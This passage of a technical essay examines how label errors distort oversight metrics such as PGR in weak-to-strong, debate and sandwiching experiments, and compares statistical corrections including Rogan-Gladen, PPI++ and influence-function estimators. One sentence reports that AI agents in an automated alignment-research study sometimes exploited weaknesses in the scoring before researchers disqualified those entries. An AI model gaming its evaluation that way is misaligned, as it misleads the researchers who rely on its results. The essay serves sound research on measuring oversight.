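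Errors concentrated on hard items can also change PGR, even when they favour no model among items of equal difficulty. The measured PGR is in effect a weighted average of the PGRs at each level of difficulty, and the levels with noisier labels get too little weight. Suppose that 80% of a test is easy, with 2% of its labels wrong, and 20% is hard, with 30% wrong. On the easy items, the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling have accuracies of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, so the student recovers 80% of the gap. On the hard items, the accuracies are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.80, so it recovers 20%. The true PGR for the whole test is 0.076/0.140 = 0.54, but the measured PGR is 0.066/0.101 = 0.66. This error is worrying for oversight research because it hides poor results on the hard items, which matter most.

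### Errors in the training labels

So far, errors in the test labels have changed the three models' scores but not their true accuracies. Errors in the training labels can lower the true accuracies. The ceiling model is especially vulnerable because it trains directly on recorded labels.

Suppose random errors in the ceiling model's training data reduce its true accuracy from 0.90 to 0.86, while the weak supervisor stays at 0.70 and the student at 0.80. Even with an error-free test set, PGR rises from 0.50 to 0.10/0.16 = 0.63. If the ceiling model's accuracy fell to 0.78, PGR would be 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, even though the student had not improved.

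The size of this effect depends on how closely the model fits its training labels. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) found that networks generally fitted noisy labels better than the truth across 90 combinations of dataset, network design and noise rate. This difference grew with the noise rate and vanished under strong regularisation, which stops a model from following its training data too closely. Training length also matters. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), models often learn real patterns in the first passes through the data and fit the label errors later. Burns and colleagues trained for only one pass on preference data and two on language tasks, which probably limited how many random errors their ceiling models memorised.

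The weak supervisor also learns from recorded labels in the original design, so training errors can affect every term in the ratio. If they lowered the weak supervisor to 0.66, the student to 0.77 and the ceiling model to 0.86, PGR would be 0.11/0.20 = 0.55. But the student is partly protected, because a small supervisor can't reproduce errors that follow no pattern. When it labels fresh examples, it makes its own mistakes but largely leaves out the human raters' random ones. The ceiling model trains directly on the raters' mistakes, so a student can actually surpass a ceiling model whose training labels are noisy.

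This may have happened in the experiments by Le and colleagues. Students trained only on the weak supervisor's labels had a PGR above 1 in five of twelve comparisons. In some of these, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was tiny, but in one it was about 3.4 points and the student beat the ceiling model by about 1.6. One possible cause is noise in the human labels. Another is that the student learned from the supervisor's probabilities, which show how close each choice was, while the ceiling model learned only from the choices themselves.

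Systematic errors are harder to reason about because they can lower the ceiling model's true accuracy while raising its measured accuracy. Suppose one kind of item makes up a tenth of both the training and test data and is always mislabelled. The ceiling model learns the error, so it gets only 20% of these items truly right, compared with 90% of the others. The errors affect the weak supervisor and the student too little to change their true accuracy, which is 70% and 80% respectively on both kinds of item.

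| Scoring | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training labels, true test labels | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Faulty training labels, true test labels | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Faulty training labels, recorded test labels | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Correcting only the test labels would change the PGR from too low to too high. To get a PGR of 0.50, the experimenter would also have to correct the training labels and retrain the ceiling model. The HH-RLHF audit trained models on several versions of the training labels and scored each model on both the original and the cleaned test labels. This design can separate the effect of training-label errors from that of test-label errors.

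### What label noise can explain in the original results

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the preference data, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

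The multiple-choice datasets had to be converted to yes-or-no questions, which changes the label error rate. Each question with one right answer became two items, one pairing it with the recorded answer and one pairing it with another option. If the recorded answer to a four-option question is wrong, the first item is mislabelled. The second is mislabelled only if the other option is the true answer, which has a one-in-three chance if that option is drawn at random. A dataset with wrong answers to 6% of its questions would therefore have wrong labels on about 4% of its items.

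Preference labels are much less reliable than the answers to most factual questions. In this experiment, the "ground truth" for each pair of responses was the one a human labeller preferred. Independent noise in these labels cannot explain why the PGR was so low. Even if a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, a true PGR of 0.5 would still be measured as 0.5 on average.

Systematic label errors could lower the performance gap recovered (PGR), but only if they affected the ceiling model far more than the others. Suppose the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model had true accuracies of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, a quarter of the test labels were wrong, and the weak supervisor and student did as well on the mislabelled pairs as on the rest. For the PGR to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the ceiling model would have to be right on only 35% of the mislabelled pairs, compared with 65% for the weak supervisor.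 Such a large difference seems unlikely, because small models can also easily learn habits such as preferring longer responses. The PGR can also be low without bad labels. In the chess results, large students recovered little of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisors, even though there should be few label errors because each label is the best move in the position.

In a later experiment on the preference data, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, because the ceiling would otherwise have been unfairly low. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

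### Values above 1 on mathematics problems

The clearest published values above 1 come from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, which trains the strong model in two stages. In the first stage, the weak model answers each training question ten times, and the strong model trains on the questions where the answers mostly agree. In the second, the trained model answers the questions left out of the first stage. The experimenters add its most consistent answers to the data and train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. The best results were as follows.

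| Models and test | Problems | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Gap, points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 1,319 | 74.8% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 5.6 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 500 | 23.8% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 9.4 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 500 | 11.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 8.2 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 1,319 | 48.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 27.3 | 0.90 |

The student with by far the largest gain over its teacher, 24.6 points, is the only one with a PGR below 1. For the other three, the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model was less than 10 points, so a small lead over the ceiling model raised PGR a lot.

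Chance could account for much of those leads, which amount to 15 problems on GSM8K and 10 or 11 on MATH. A lead of 15 on GSM8K would be statistically significant only if there were at most 58 problems, out of 1,319, that either the student or the ceiling model got right and the other got wrong. For a lead of 10 on MATH, the limit is 26 of 500. Two models with different training would probably differ on more problems than that. The headline figures are also the best of 20 to 24 versions of the method on each of these three tests. On GSM8K with Llama 3, 10 of the 24 versions beat the ceiling model, but these results are not independent because they share one ceiling score. If that score was unluckily low, every PGR was too high.

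A larger test supports this explanation. When the researchers scored the DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH problems, the best PGR from the small test fell from 1.27 to 1.07. They attribute the lower ratios to the weak model's lower score, which widened the gap. But the wider gap alone would have lowered the PGR only to 1.20 if the student had kept its 2.2-point lead over the ceiling model, and that lead shrank to 0.8 points. Of the 13 versions tested on both sets, seven beat the ceiling model on 500 problems and three did so on 5,000. The largest remaining lead, 1.2 points or 59 problems, might be significant on its own, but it is again the best of 13.

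There may also have been a real advantage, because the ceiling model does not necessarily show the most that the strong model can do. It trained on the datasets' own solutions, while the final student trained on solutions that models had written and the experimenters had selected for consistency. The form of the training answers matters too. On GSM8K, a ceiling model scored 80.4% when trained on step-by-step solutions and 30.9% when trained on bare answers, although the labels were equally correct. The weak model was a finished chat model that had already learned to explain its work clearly, so a student could learn a better way of writing solutions from it than the ceiling model learned from the datasets.

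Label errors are a less likely explanation. Independent errors in the test answers cannot move a student from below the ceiling model to above it. If GSM8K's training and test answers contain similar mistakes, the ceiling model, rather than the student, would learn to repeat them, which would lower the PGR. Random errors in the ceiling model's training data would raise the PGR, but nobody has measured by how much here. The simplest test would be to train the ceiling model on corrected solutions with the same two-stage selection and see whether the student still beats it.

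### From 0.23 to 0.97

The highest-profile use of PGR is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked whether AI agents could invent better ways to train a strong model from a weak model's labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. In the main task, the models chose the better of two chat responses. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human preferences, and the test set combined held-out pairs from these with pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

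Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

A PGR of 0.97 means that the student agreed with the recorded labels almost as often as the ceiling model did. It may not have been right almost as often, because some labels are wrong or disputed. Land and Bikel found many such labels in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Some were for pairs with no clearly better response, where agreeing with the label shows only that a model shares the labeller's taste.

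If the errors are independent of the models, both 0.23 and 0.97 are right on average. If the student tends to match the wrong labels, 0.97 is too high. Wen and colleagues do not report the three accuracies behind the ratio, so this example uses invented numbers to show how large the bias could be. Suppose the weak model scores 0.60, the ceiling model scores 0.80, and 5% of the labels are wrong. With a PGR of 0.97, the student scores 0.794. One reward model in Land and Bikel's audit matched the wrong labels 40 percentage points more often than its peers. If the student matched them that much more often than both the weak and ceiling models, its true gain would be 0.194 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.154, and the true PGR would be 0.77. In the worst case, where the student matches every wrong label and the other two models match none, the true PGR would be 0.47.

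The improvement over the human-tuned methods is more certain than its exact size. In the same example, the best human-tuned method would score 0.646, about 15 points below the agents' method. A 5% label error rate can change the difference between two accuracies by at most 10 points, so label errors could not produce the whole improvement. The same argument holds for any performance gap above 13.5 points. The researchers chose this pair of models partly because the performance gap was substantial, but they do not say how large it was.

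Repeated testing is a separate reason to doubt the last few hundredths of PGR. The agents could score their predictions against the same test labels as often as they liked. If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.85 and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.05, the expected highest score would be about 0.97. Choosing methods by their scores also favours those that match the recorded labels, even where the labels are wrong. The agents also sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified those entries.

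The ceiling model is another difficulty because it was trained only on HelpSteer's labels, while part of the test comes from other sources. Le and colleagues found that reward models, even those trained on human labels, often lose several points when tested on a new preference dataset. If the ceiling model has this weakness, it would be easier to match on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and a PGR near 1 would mean that the student had matched a model performing below its potential.

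Results on other tasks provide better evidence that the agents found something useful. The researchers applied the best method to mathematics and programming, adjusting its settings but not its design. According to Anthropic, it reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human-tuned result. The labels for these tasks depend on whether a solution is correct, so a method that had only adapted to quirks of chat preferences would have been unlikely to succeed. The second method the researchers transferred reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programming.

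The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy on held-out preferences rose by 0.5 points, which was within measurement noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small-scale experiments, so the trial doesn't show whether the method behind the 0.97 would have done better. Independent label errors are unlikely to have hidden a large improvement. Even if 20% of the preferences were wrong, a measured gain of 0.5 points would mean a true gain of only about 0.8 points. The researchers suspect that the way they asked the larger model for its preferences gave too weak a signal to correct the training labels.

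## Can the noise be corrected statistically?

Relabelling a whole test set is expensive. A relabelled random sample, called a calibration set, costs much less and shows how often the scoring is wrong for each arm. Several estimators combine the calibration set with the recorded labels on the remaining items to estimate each arm's true accuracy.

The same invented experiment illustrates each correction method. It compares debate with a baseline on two-option questions, 10% of which are mislabelled. For 2,000 questions, the experimenters have only the recorded labels, which mark the baseline correct on 1,360 (0.68) and debate correct on 1,440 (0.72). For another 200 questions, drawn at random from the same source, they also have trusted labels.

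| Judgments on the 200 calibration questions | Baseline | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right, marked correct | 130 | 142 |
| Truly right, marked incorrect | 10 | 18 |
| Truly wrong, marked correct | 10 | 2 |
| Truly wrong, marked incorrect | 50 | 38 |

Suppose the baseline is truly right on 1,380 of the 2,000 questions and debate on 1,600. The true gain is 0.11, but the measured gain is 0.04. The noise is model-correlated because debate usually answers the mislabelled questions correctly, while the baseline does so only about half the time.

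### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In an oversight experiment, being right corresponds to having the disease, and the recorded label corresponds to the test result.

On a two-option question, the scorer treats a judgment properly exactly when the recorded label is right. An arm's sensitivity is therefore the chance that the label is right when the judgment is right, and its specificity is the chance that the label is right when the judgment is wrong. An arm collects points from both kinds of judgment:

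*m* = sensitivity × *a* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *a*).

Solving for the true accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

*a* = (*m* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction adds specificity to the measured accuracy, subtracts 1, and divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the calibration set, the baseline has a sensitivity of 130/140 = 0.929 and a specificity of 50/60 = 0.833, so its J is 0.762 and its corrected accuracy is (0.68 + 0.833 − 1)/0.762 = 0.674. Debate has a sensitivity of 142/160 = 0.888 and a specificity of 38/40 = 0.95, so its J is 0.838 and its corrected accuracy is (0.72 + 0.95 − 1)/0.838 = 0.80. The corrected gain is 0.126, which is much closer to the true gain of 0.11 than the measured gain of 0.04 is.

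The division by J also magnifies chance errors. If the measured accuracy is one point too high by luck, the corrected one is 1/J points too high, and errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as approximately

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*n*₀ + *a*² × Se(1 − Se)/*n*₁] / J²,

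where Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of items with recorded labels only, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of calibration items that the arm truly gets right and wrong. A J of 0.8 multiplies the variance by 1.6, a J of 0.5 by 4 and a J of 0.2 by 25.

For the baseline, the formula gives a standard error of 0.031. The 200 trusted labels on their own give an accuracy of 140/200 = 0.70 with a standard error of 0.032, so the other 2,000 labels have added almost nothing. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than simply using the trusted labels. If labels are wrong at the same rate *e* for right and wrong judgments, and the supply of recorded labels is unlimited, it helps only when

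*a*(1 − *a*) > *e*(1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)².

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a Rogan-Gladen correction of a judge's measured accuracy is more precise than discarding the recorded labels and correctly relabeling half the items only when the judge's true accuracy is between 0.17 and 0.83. If more than about 14.6% are wrong, the correction is never more precise. Many of the judges in debate experiments score above 0.83, so for them the correction may be less precise than relabeling half the items.

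### One calibration for both arms

Experimenters can halve the labelling cost by calibrating one arm and applying its sensitivity and specificity to the other. The false-positive term then cancels from the difference, and the corrected gain is the measured gain divided by J. Dividing the published debate and sandwiching gains by 1 − 2*e* is a correction of this kind. The correction is valid if the noise is independent, because both arms then have the same sensitivity and specificity.

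In the invented experiment they differ, and the shared correction gives 0.04/0.762 = 0.053. Its 95% interval, roughly 0.025 to 0.080, does not include the true gain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that borrowed calibration causes in the uncalibrated arm:

[*a* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *a*) × (difference in specificity)] / J of the calibrated arm.

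For debate, the bias is (0.80 × −0.041 − 0.20 × 0.117)/0.762 = −0.074, so its estimated accuracy is 0.726 instead of 0.80. More recorded labels would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not remove the bias.

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true accuracy gap of 0.05, scored by an imperfect AI judge. In one set of simulations, the judge's J was always 0.05 higher for the second model than for the first, and both fell together. Intervals from the shared correction missed the true gap too often even at moderate J, and missed it more often as J fell. In the other set, J for the first model stayed at 0.30 while the difference in J between the models grew. By the time that difference reached 0.30, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected scores.

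The shared correction did even worse in a test on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Two AI judges read their reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the trusted labels. Fiedler calibrated the judges on Qwen's answers only, treating Qwen as an established model and Gemma as a new one. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind with one judge (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3) and 21.8 points behind with the other (11.7 to 34.1). The uncorrected scores were closer to the truth, putting Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind.

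The cause was a large difference in sensitivity. The judges accepted 98% to 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Comparing J between the two models would have revealed the problem here, since the intervals for the difference clearly excluded zero. But on mathematics questions, where those intervals included zero, the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind even though the models were almost exactly equal. With a small calibration set, a test can miss a difference in J large enough to distort the comparison between models.

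Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem in comparisons between successive versions of coding agents. Three AI judges assessed the agents' attempts at 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the tasks' hidden tests supplied the reference labels. The judges' uncorrected comparisons of 20 pairs of versions were off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected each new version's score with error rates from the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and the correction increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. Some of this increase was amplified sampling noise, but for simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the version, the average error rose by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

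These judges were far worse scorers than most answer keys. Their median J was between 0.19 and 0.38 on the version pairs, while a two-option test with 5% to 10% of its labels wrong at random has a J of 0.8 to 0.9. Dividing by 0.8 increases an error by only a quarter, so with an ordinary answer key, a shared correction is unlikely to turn a small bias into a huge one. However, it still leaves any bias that comes from one arm sharing the key's mistakes.

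A scorer with high overall accuracy can still produce such a bias. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested six models on questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, using prompts that pressed the models to different degrees. An automatic scorer judged whether each response made an unsupported claim. In an audit of 288 responses, it agreed with a reference rater (another AI model) 92% of the time, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. By the scorer's labels on 300 matched cases, a follow-up in which the user expressed confidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral follow-up. By the reference rater's labels, the increase was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

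Calibrating each arm separately removes this bias but needs many more trusted labels. Crayton tried it on another pair of prompts, with 48 audited responses per prompt. The automatic scorer gave a difference of 11.3 points, and the reference rater gave 7.0. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

### Adding a measured correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured gain without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It subtracts the gain measured with the recorded labels from the true gain in the calibration set, then adds the difference to the gain measured on the other questions. In the 200 calibration questions, the true gain is (160 − 140)/200 = 0.10 and the measured gain is (144 − 140)/200 = 0.02, a difference of 0.08. Adding 0.08 to the 0.04 measured on the other 2,000 questions gives an estimated gain of 0.12.

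This estimate is right on average whatever the pattern of errors, including model-correlated noise, provided the calibration questions are a random sample and their trusted labels are right. But it can be less precise than the trusted labels alone, because it brings in the random scatter of the recorded ones. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning parameter, λ, to control how much the recorded labels count:

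corrected gain = true gain in calibration set + λ × (measured gain elsewhere − measured gain in calibration set).

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the recorded labels. The best value is

λ = *N*/(*N* + *n*) × covariance of true and recorded differences / variance of recorded differences,

where *N* is the number of questions without trusted labels and *n* the number with them. Each question's difference is debate's score minus the baseline's, so it is 1, 0 or −1.

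The covariance depends on how the arms' judgments pair up. Suppose that, by the recorded labels, only debate is right on 23 of the calibration questions and only the baseline is right on 19. By the trusted labels, only debate is right on 22 of those 23 and on 9 of those 19. The covariance is then 0.108 and the variance 0.210, so λ = (2,000/2,200) × 0.108/0.210 = 0.47. The corrected gain is 0.10 + 0.47 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.109.

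The third estimator replaces each recorded difference with its average true value, which can be calculated from the same counts. When the recorded labels favour debate, debate's true advantage averages (22 − 1)/23 = 0.91 points per question. When they favour the baseline, debate's true disadvantage averages (10 − 9)/19 = 0.05 points, because the baseline's recorded wins are wrong almost as often as they are right. If both arms give the same judgment, the difference is zero whatever the label. Suppose the recorded labels favour debate on 273 of all 2,200 questions and the baseline on 189. The estimate is then (273 × 0.91 − 189 × 0.05)/2,200 = 0.109.

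Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive this kind of estimator from the *efficient influence function*. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one gives the smallest variance an estimator can achieve in large samples without further assumptions.

| Estimate for the invented experiment | Gain | Approximate 95% interval |
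|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels only | 0.040 | 0.020 to 0.060 |
| Rogan-Gladen, baseline's calibration for both arms | 0.053 | 0.025 to 0.080 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | 0.126 | 0.049 to 0.203 |
| 200 trusted labels only | 0.100 | 0.038 to 0.162 |
| PPI | 0.120 | 0.056 to 0.184 |
| PPI++ | 0.109 | 0.056 to 0.163 |
| Efficient influence function | 0.109 | 0.062 to 0.156 |

The two narrowest intervals miss the true gain of 0.11. Among the rest, the PPI++ interval is 14% narrower than the interval from trusted labels alone, and the influence-function estimator's is 24% narrower. For PPI++, using ten times as many recorded labels as trusted ones narrows the interval as much as adding a few dozen trusted labels would. For the influence-function estimator, the equivalent number of trusted labels is somewhat higher.

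Chen and colleagues prove that well-tuned PPI++ and the influence-function estimator have the same large-sample variance when estimating a single accuracy, where each score is 1 or 0. They also prove that in this case plain PPI has a higher variance, and that Rogan-Gladen has the highest unless the scoring is perfect. The influence-function estimator can do better than PPI++ on paired differences, because these can take three values and PPI++ fits a straight line through them.

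In their simulations with 2,000 items, PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. They also used AI judges to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot over another, with trusted human preferences for a tenth of the comparisons. The average interval was 27 to 30 points wide with the better estimators and 76 to 96 points wide, most of the possible range, with Rogan-Gladen.

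Statistical correction may only slightly reduce the number of trusted labels needed to compare two arms. In Li's study, 80 tasks with trusted outcomes for both versions gave an interval 14.9 points wide. Plain PPI widened it to 19.8, and PPI++ narrowed it only to 14.2. The median correlation between the judged and true differences was 0.21. An answer key with few errors would do better, but two arms usually get the same result on many questions, so relatively few questions provide information about the gain.

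PPI++ was also inaccurate in Fiedler's biology test. It correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true value. When the scorer is poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the trusted sample, so an unlucky sample probably explains much of the overestimate.

Sharing a calibration set between arms would not fix PPI++ either. Fiedler shows that if the trusted labels come from only one arm, PPI++ can be unbiased for the other arm only when λ = 1/J and both arms have the same sensitivity and specificity. Setting λ = 1/J makes PPI++ the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

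### Calibration questions that do not match the test

PPI assumes that the recorded labels misstate accuracy by the same amount, on average, in the calibration set and the test. This assumption can fail even when the label errors are independent. Suppose 10% of the labels on a two-option test are wrong, and the judge's true accuracy is 0.60 on the test but 0.90 on an easier calibration set. The measured accuracies are 0.58 and 0.82. PPI adds the 0.08 shortfall from the calibration set to 0.58 and gets 0.66. With λ = 0.5, PPI++ gets 0.90 + 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.82) = 0.78. Rogan-Gladen gets (0.58 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 0.60, which is the true accuracy.

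Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. Their simulations varied the accuracy on the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75 while holding sensitivity and specificity fixed, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. That advantage disappears if the label error rate also changes with difficulty, as it did between the checkers' easiest and hardest Olympiad problems.

Difficulty-dependent noise does not bias any of these estimators if the calibration questions are a random sample of the test and each arm has its own calibration. The sample then contains hard and easy questions in the right proportions. Bias can arise when experimenters use error rates measured elsewhere, or deliberately check more hard questions than easy ones. Crayton found that the reference rater agreed with 67% of the scorer's flags for unsupported claims in an audit weighted towards difficult cases, and with 96%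 in a balanced one. Both figures are for responses to the neutral prompt.

The remedy is to estimate the correction separately for each difficulty level and weight it by that level's share of the test. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard items, the true gain was 0.30 on the hard items and zero on the easy ones, while the measured gain on the hard items was 0.12. Suppose experimenters relabel 100 items from each group and find that the recorded labels understate the gain by 0.18 on the hard items and by nothing on the easy ones. Weighting these differences by 0.2 and 0.8 gives an overall correction of 0.036, which raises the measured gain from 0.024 to the true value of 0.06. Pooling the 200 relabelled items without weights would give a correction of 0.09 and a gain of 0.114, nearly double the true gain.

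Correcting each difficulty level separately requires enough trusted labels at each level. With 50 trusted labels on hard items and 30% of the recorded labels wrong, the estimate of 1 − 2*e* is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.13. Shifting that estimate by one standard error in either direction changes the corrected overall gain to 0.045 or 0.089. Chen and colleagues outline an alternative that treats difficulty as a continuous variable. It uses each item's features and recorded score to predict whether the judgment is actually correct, then adjusts for how likely the item was to receive a trusted label.

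### When only bounds are available

Sometimes an earlier audit gives a range for the error rates, but the new experiment has no calibration set. Suppose that for debate, sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and the share of wrong judgments marked correct is between 0.02 and 0.10. For the baseline, the ranges are 0.88 to 0.98 and 0.10 to 0.25. Across all combinations of these values, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true accuracy of 0.73 to 0.84 for debate and 0.59 to 0.74 for the baseline, so the gain could be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.25. Recording more labels would make the measured accuracies more precise but would not narrow this range.

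Even a few trusted labels help, because they favour some values within the bounds over others. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine the two kinds of information by constrained maximum likelihood. They look for the true accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed counts most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within set limits. (They estimate a model's failure rate, but the mathematics is the same.)

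The limits on sensitivity and specificity can come from outside sources, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculated them from the trusted labels, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true rates. With the invented counts, the most probable accuracies without limits are 0.686 for the baseline and 0.80 for debate. The corresponding sensitivities and specificities already lie inside the ranges, so applying the limits leaves the estimated gain at 0.114.

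Limits matter more when trusted labels are scarce, because the unconstrained estimate can then take implausible values. On two datasets about toxic comments and unsafe responses, the constrained method reduced mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9%. A version that grouped items by the AI judge's confidence and used separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%.

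If the limits exclude the true error rates, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the number of recorded labels grows. Shen and colleagues prove this for the case where the experimenter fixes the error rates exactly. Wrong limits can still help in a small study if they reduce random error by more than the bias they add, but a larger study would do better without them. For an oversight gain, applying limits taken from one arm to both would also bring back the problem of shared calibration.

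### Correcting without trusted labels

Without any trusted labels, error rates have to be estimated from the agreement between several imperfect labellers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of clinicians who had assessed the same patients, when nobody knew the right assessments. The method starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate each labeller's error rates, then makes new guesses that give more weight to the more accurate labellers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

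If there are two options and each labeller is equally accurate whichever one is correct, the accuracies of three labellers can be calculated from how often each pair agrees. Let *c* be twice a labeller's accuracy minus one. If the labellers' errors are independent, two labellers agree with probability (1 + *c*₁*c*₂)/2, so the three observed agreement rates give three equations for the three accuracies. For example, if each pair agrees on 82% of questions, every *c*² is 0.64, every *c* is 0.80, and each labeller is right 90% of the time.

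This method underestimates the error rate when labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the three labellers is still wrong on 10% of questions, but all three share half of those errors. Each pair now agrees on 90% of questions, and the calculation gives an error rate of 5.3%. If they shared all their errors, they would always agree and the estimated error rate would be zero.

An experimenter might treat the answer key and the two arms as the three labellers. In the invented experiment, the key agrees with the baseline on 68% of the 2,000 questions and with debate on 72%, while the two arms agree with each other on 79%. Solving the equations gives estimated accuracies of 0.84 for the baseline and 0.92 for debate, and an estimated label error rate of 24%. The true figures are 0.69, 0.80 and 10%. The two arms tend to fail on the same questions, which raises their agreement with each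 other and leads the method to overestimate both their accuracy and the key's error rate. By luck, the estimated gain of 0.08 is closer to the true gain of 0.11 than the measured gain of 0.04 is.

Hui and Walter found in 1980 that two tests are enough if they are applied to two populations with different disease rates. Each population provides three independent frequencies, which gives six frequencies to estimate six unknowns: the two disease rates and each test's sensitivity and specificity. In an oversight experiment, the tests could be two answer checkers and the populations could be solutions from a weak model and a strong one.

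This correction works only if the checkers' errors are independent and each checker has the same error rates in both populations. Estimating the six unknowns uses all six frequencies, so the data can't test either assumption. Both are doubtful here, because the two checkers may share a wrong reference answer and a stronger model's wrong solutions may be harder to detect. Li found that AI judges accepted failed attempts more often when they came from better coding agents.

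Agreement can mislead in other uses too. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) studies whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, using only unreliable annotations. It warns that adjusting the probabilities to match the annotators' agreement can make them less accurate. Experimenters could add a term for shared errors to these methods, but they would have to estimate its size, most reliably from a set of trusted labels.

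### A corrected interval for PGR

Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to all three models leaves PGR unchanged, because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same J. If model-correlated noise has distorted the ratio, each model therefore needs its own correction.

Suppose the baseline's counts belong to a weak supervisor and debate's to a student, and that a ceiling model has learned some of the answer key's errors. The ceiling model is truly right on 172 of the 200 calibration questions (0.86), but it matches 14 of the 20 wrong labels, so the recorded labels mark it correct on 180 (0.90). They also mark it correct on 1,800 of the other 2,000. The measured PGR on the 2,000 questions is

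(0.72 − 0.68)/(0.90 − 0.68) = 0.18.

The influence-function estimates of the three true accuracies are 0.686, 0.80 and 0.86, which give

(0.80 − 0.686)/(0.86 − 0.686) = 0.65.

If the ceiling model's true accuracy on the 2,000 questions is also 0.86, this matches the true PGR. The correction does not undo any harm that faulty training labels did to the ceiling model.

An interval for the corrected ratio has to allow for chance in both sets of questions and for the fact that the three models answered the same ones. Resampling can handle both:

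1. Draw 200 calibration questions at random, with replacement, and 2,000 of the others. Keep the three models' judgments on each question together.
2. Recalculate all three corrections and the corrected accuracies.
3. Record the student's gain and the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.

*A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes a general version of this procedure, including an initial round of resampling to choose λ. Fiedler also resamples the trusted and untrusted items separately and keeps the two models' answers to each question paired.

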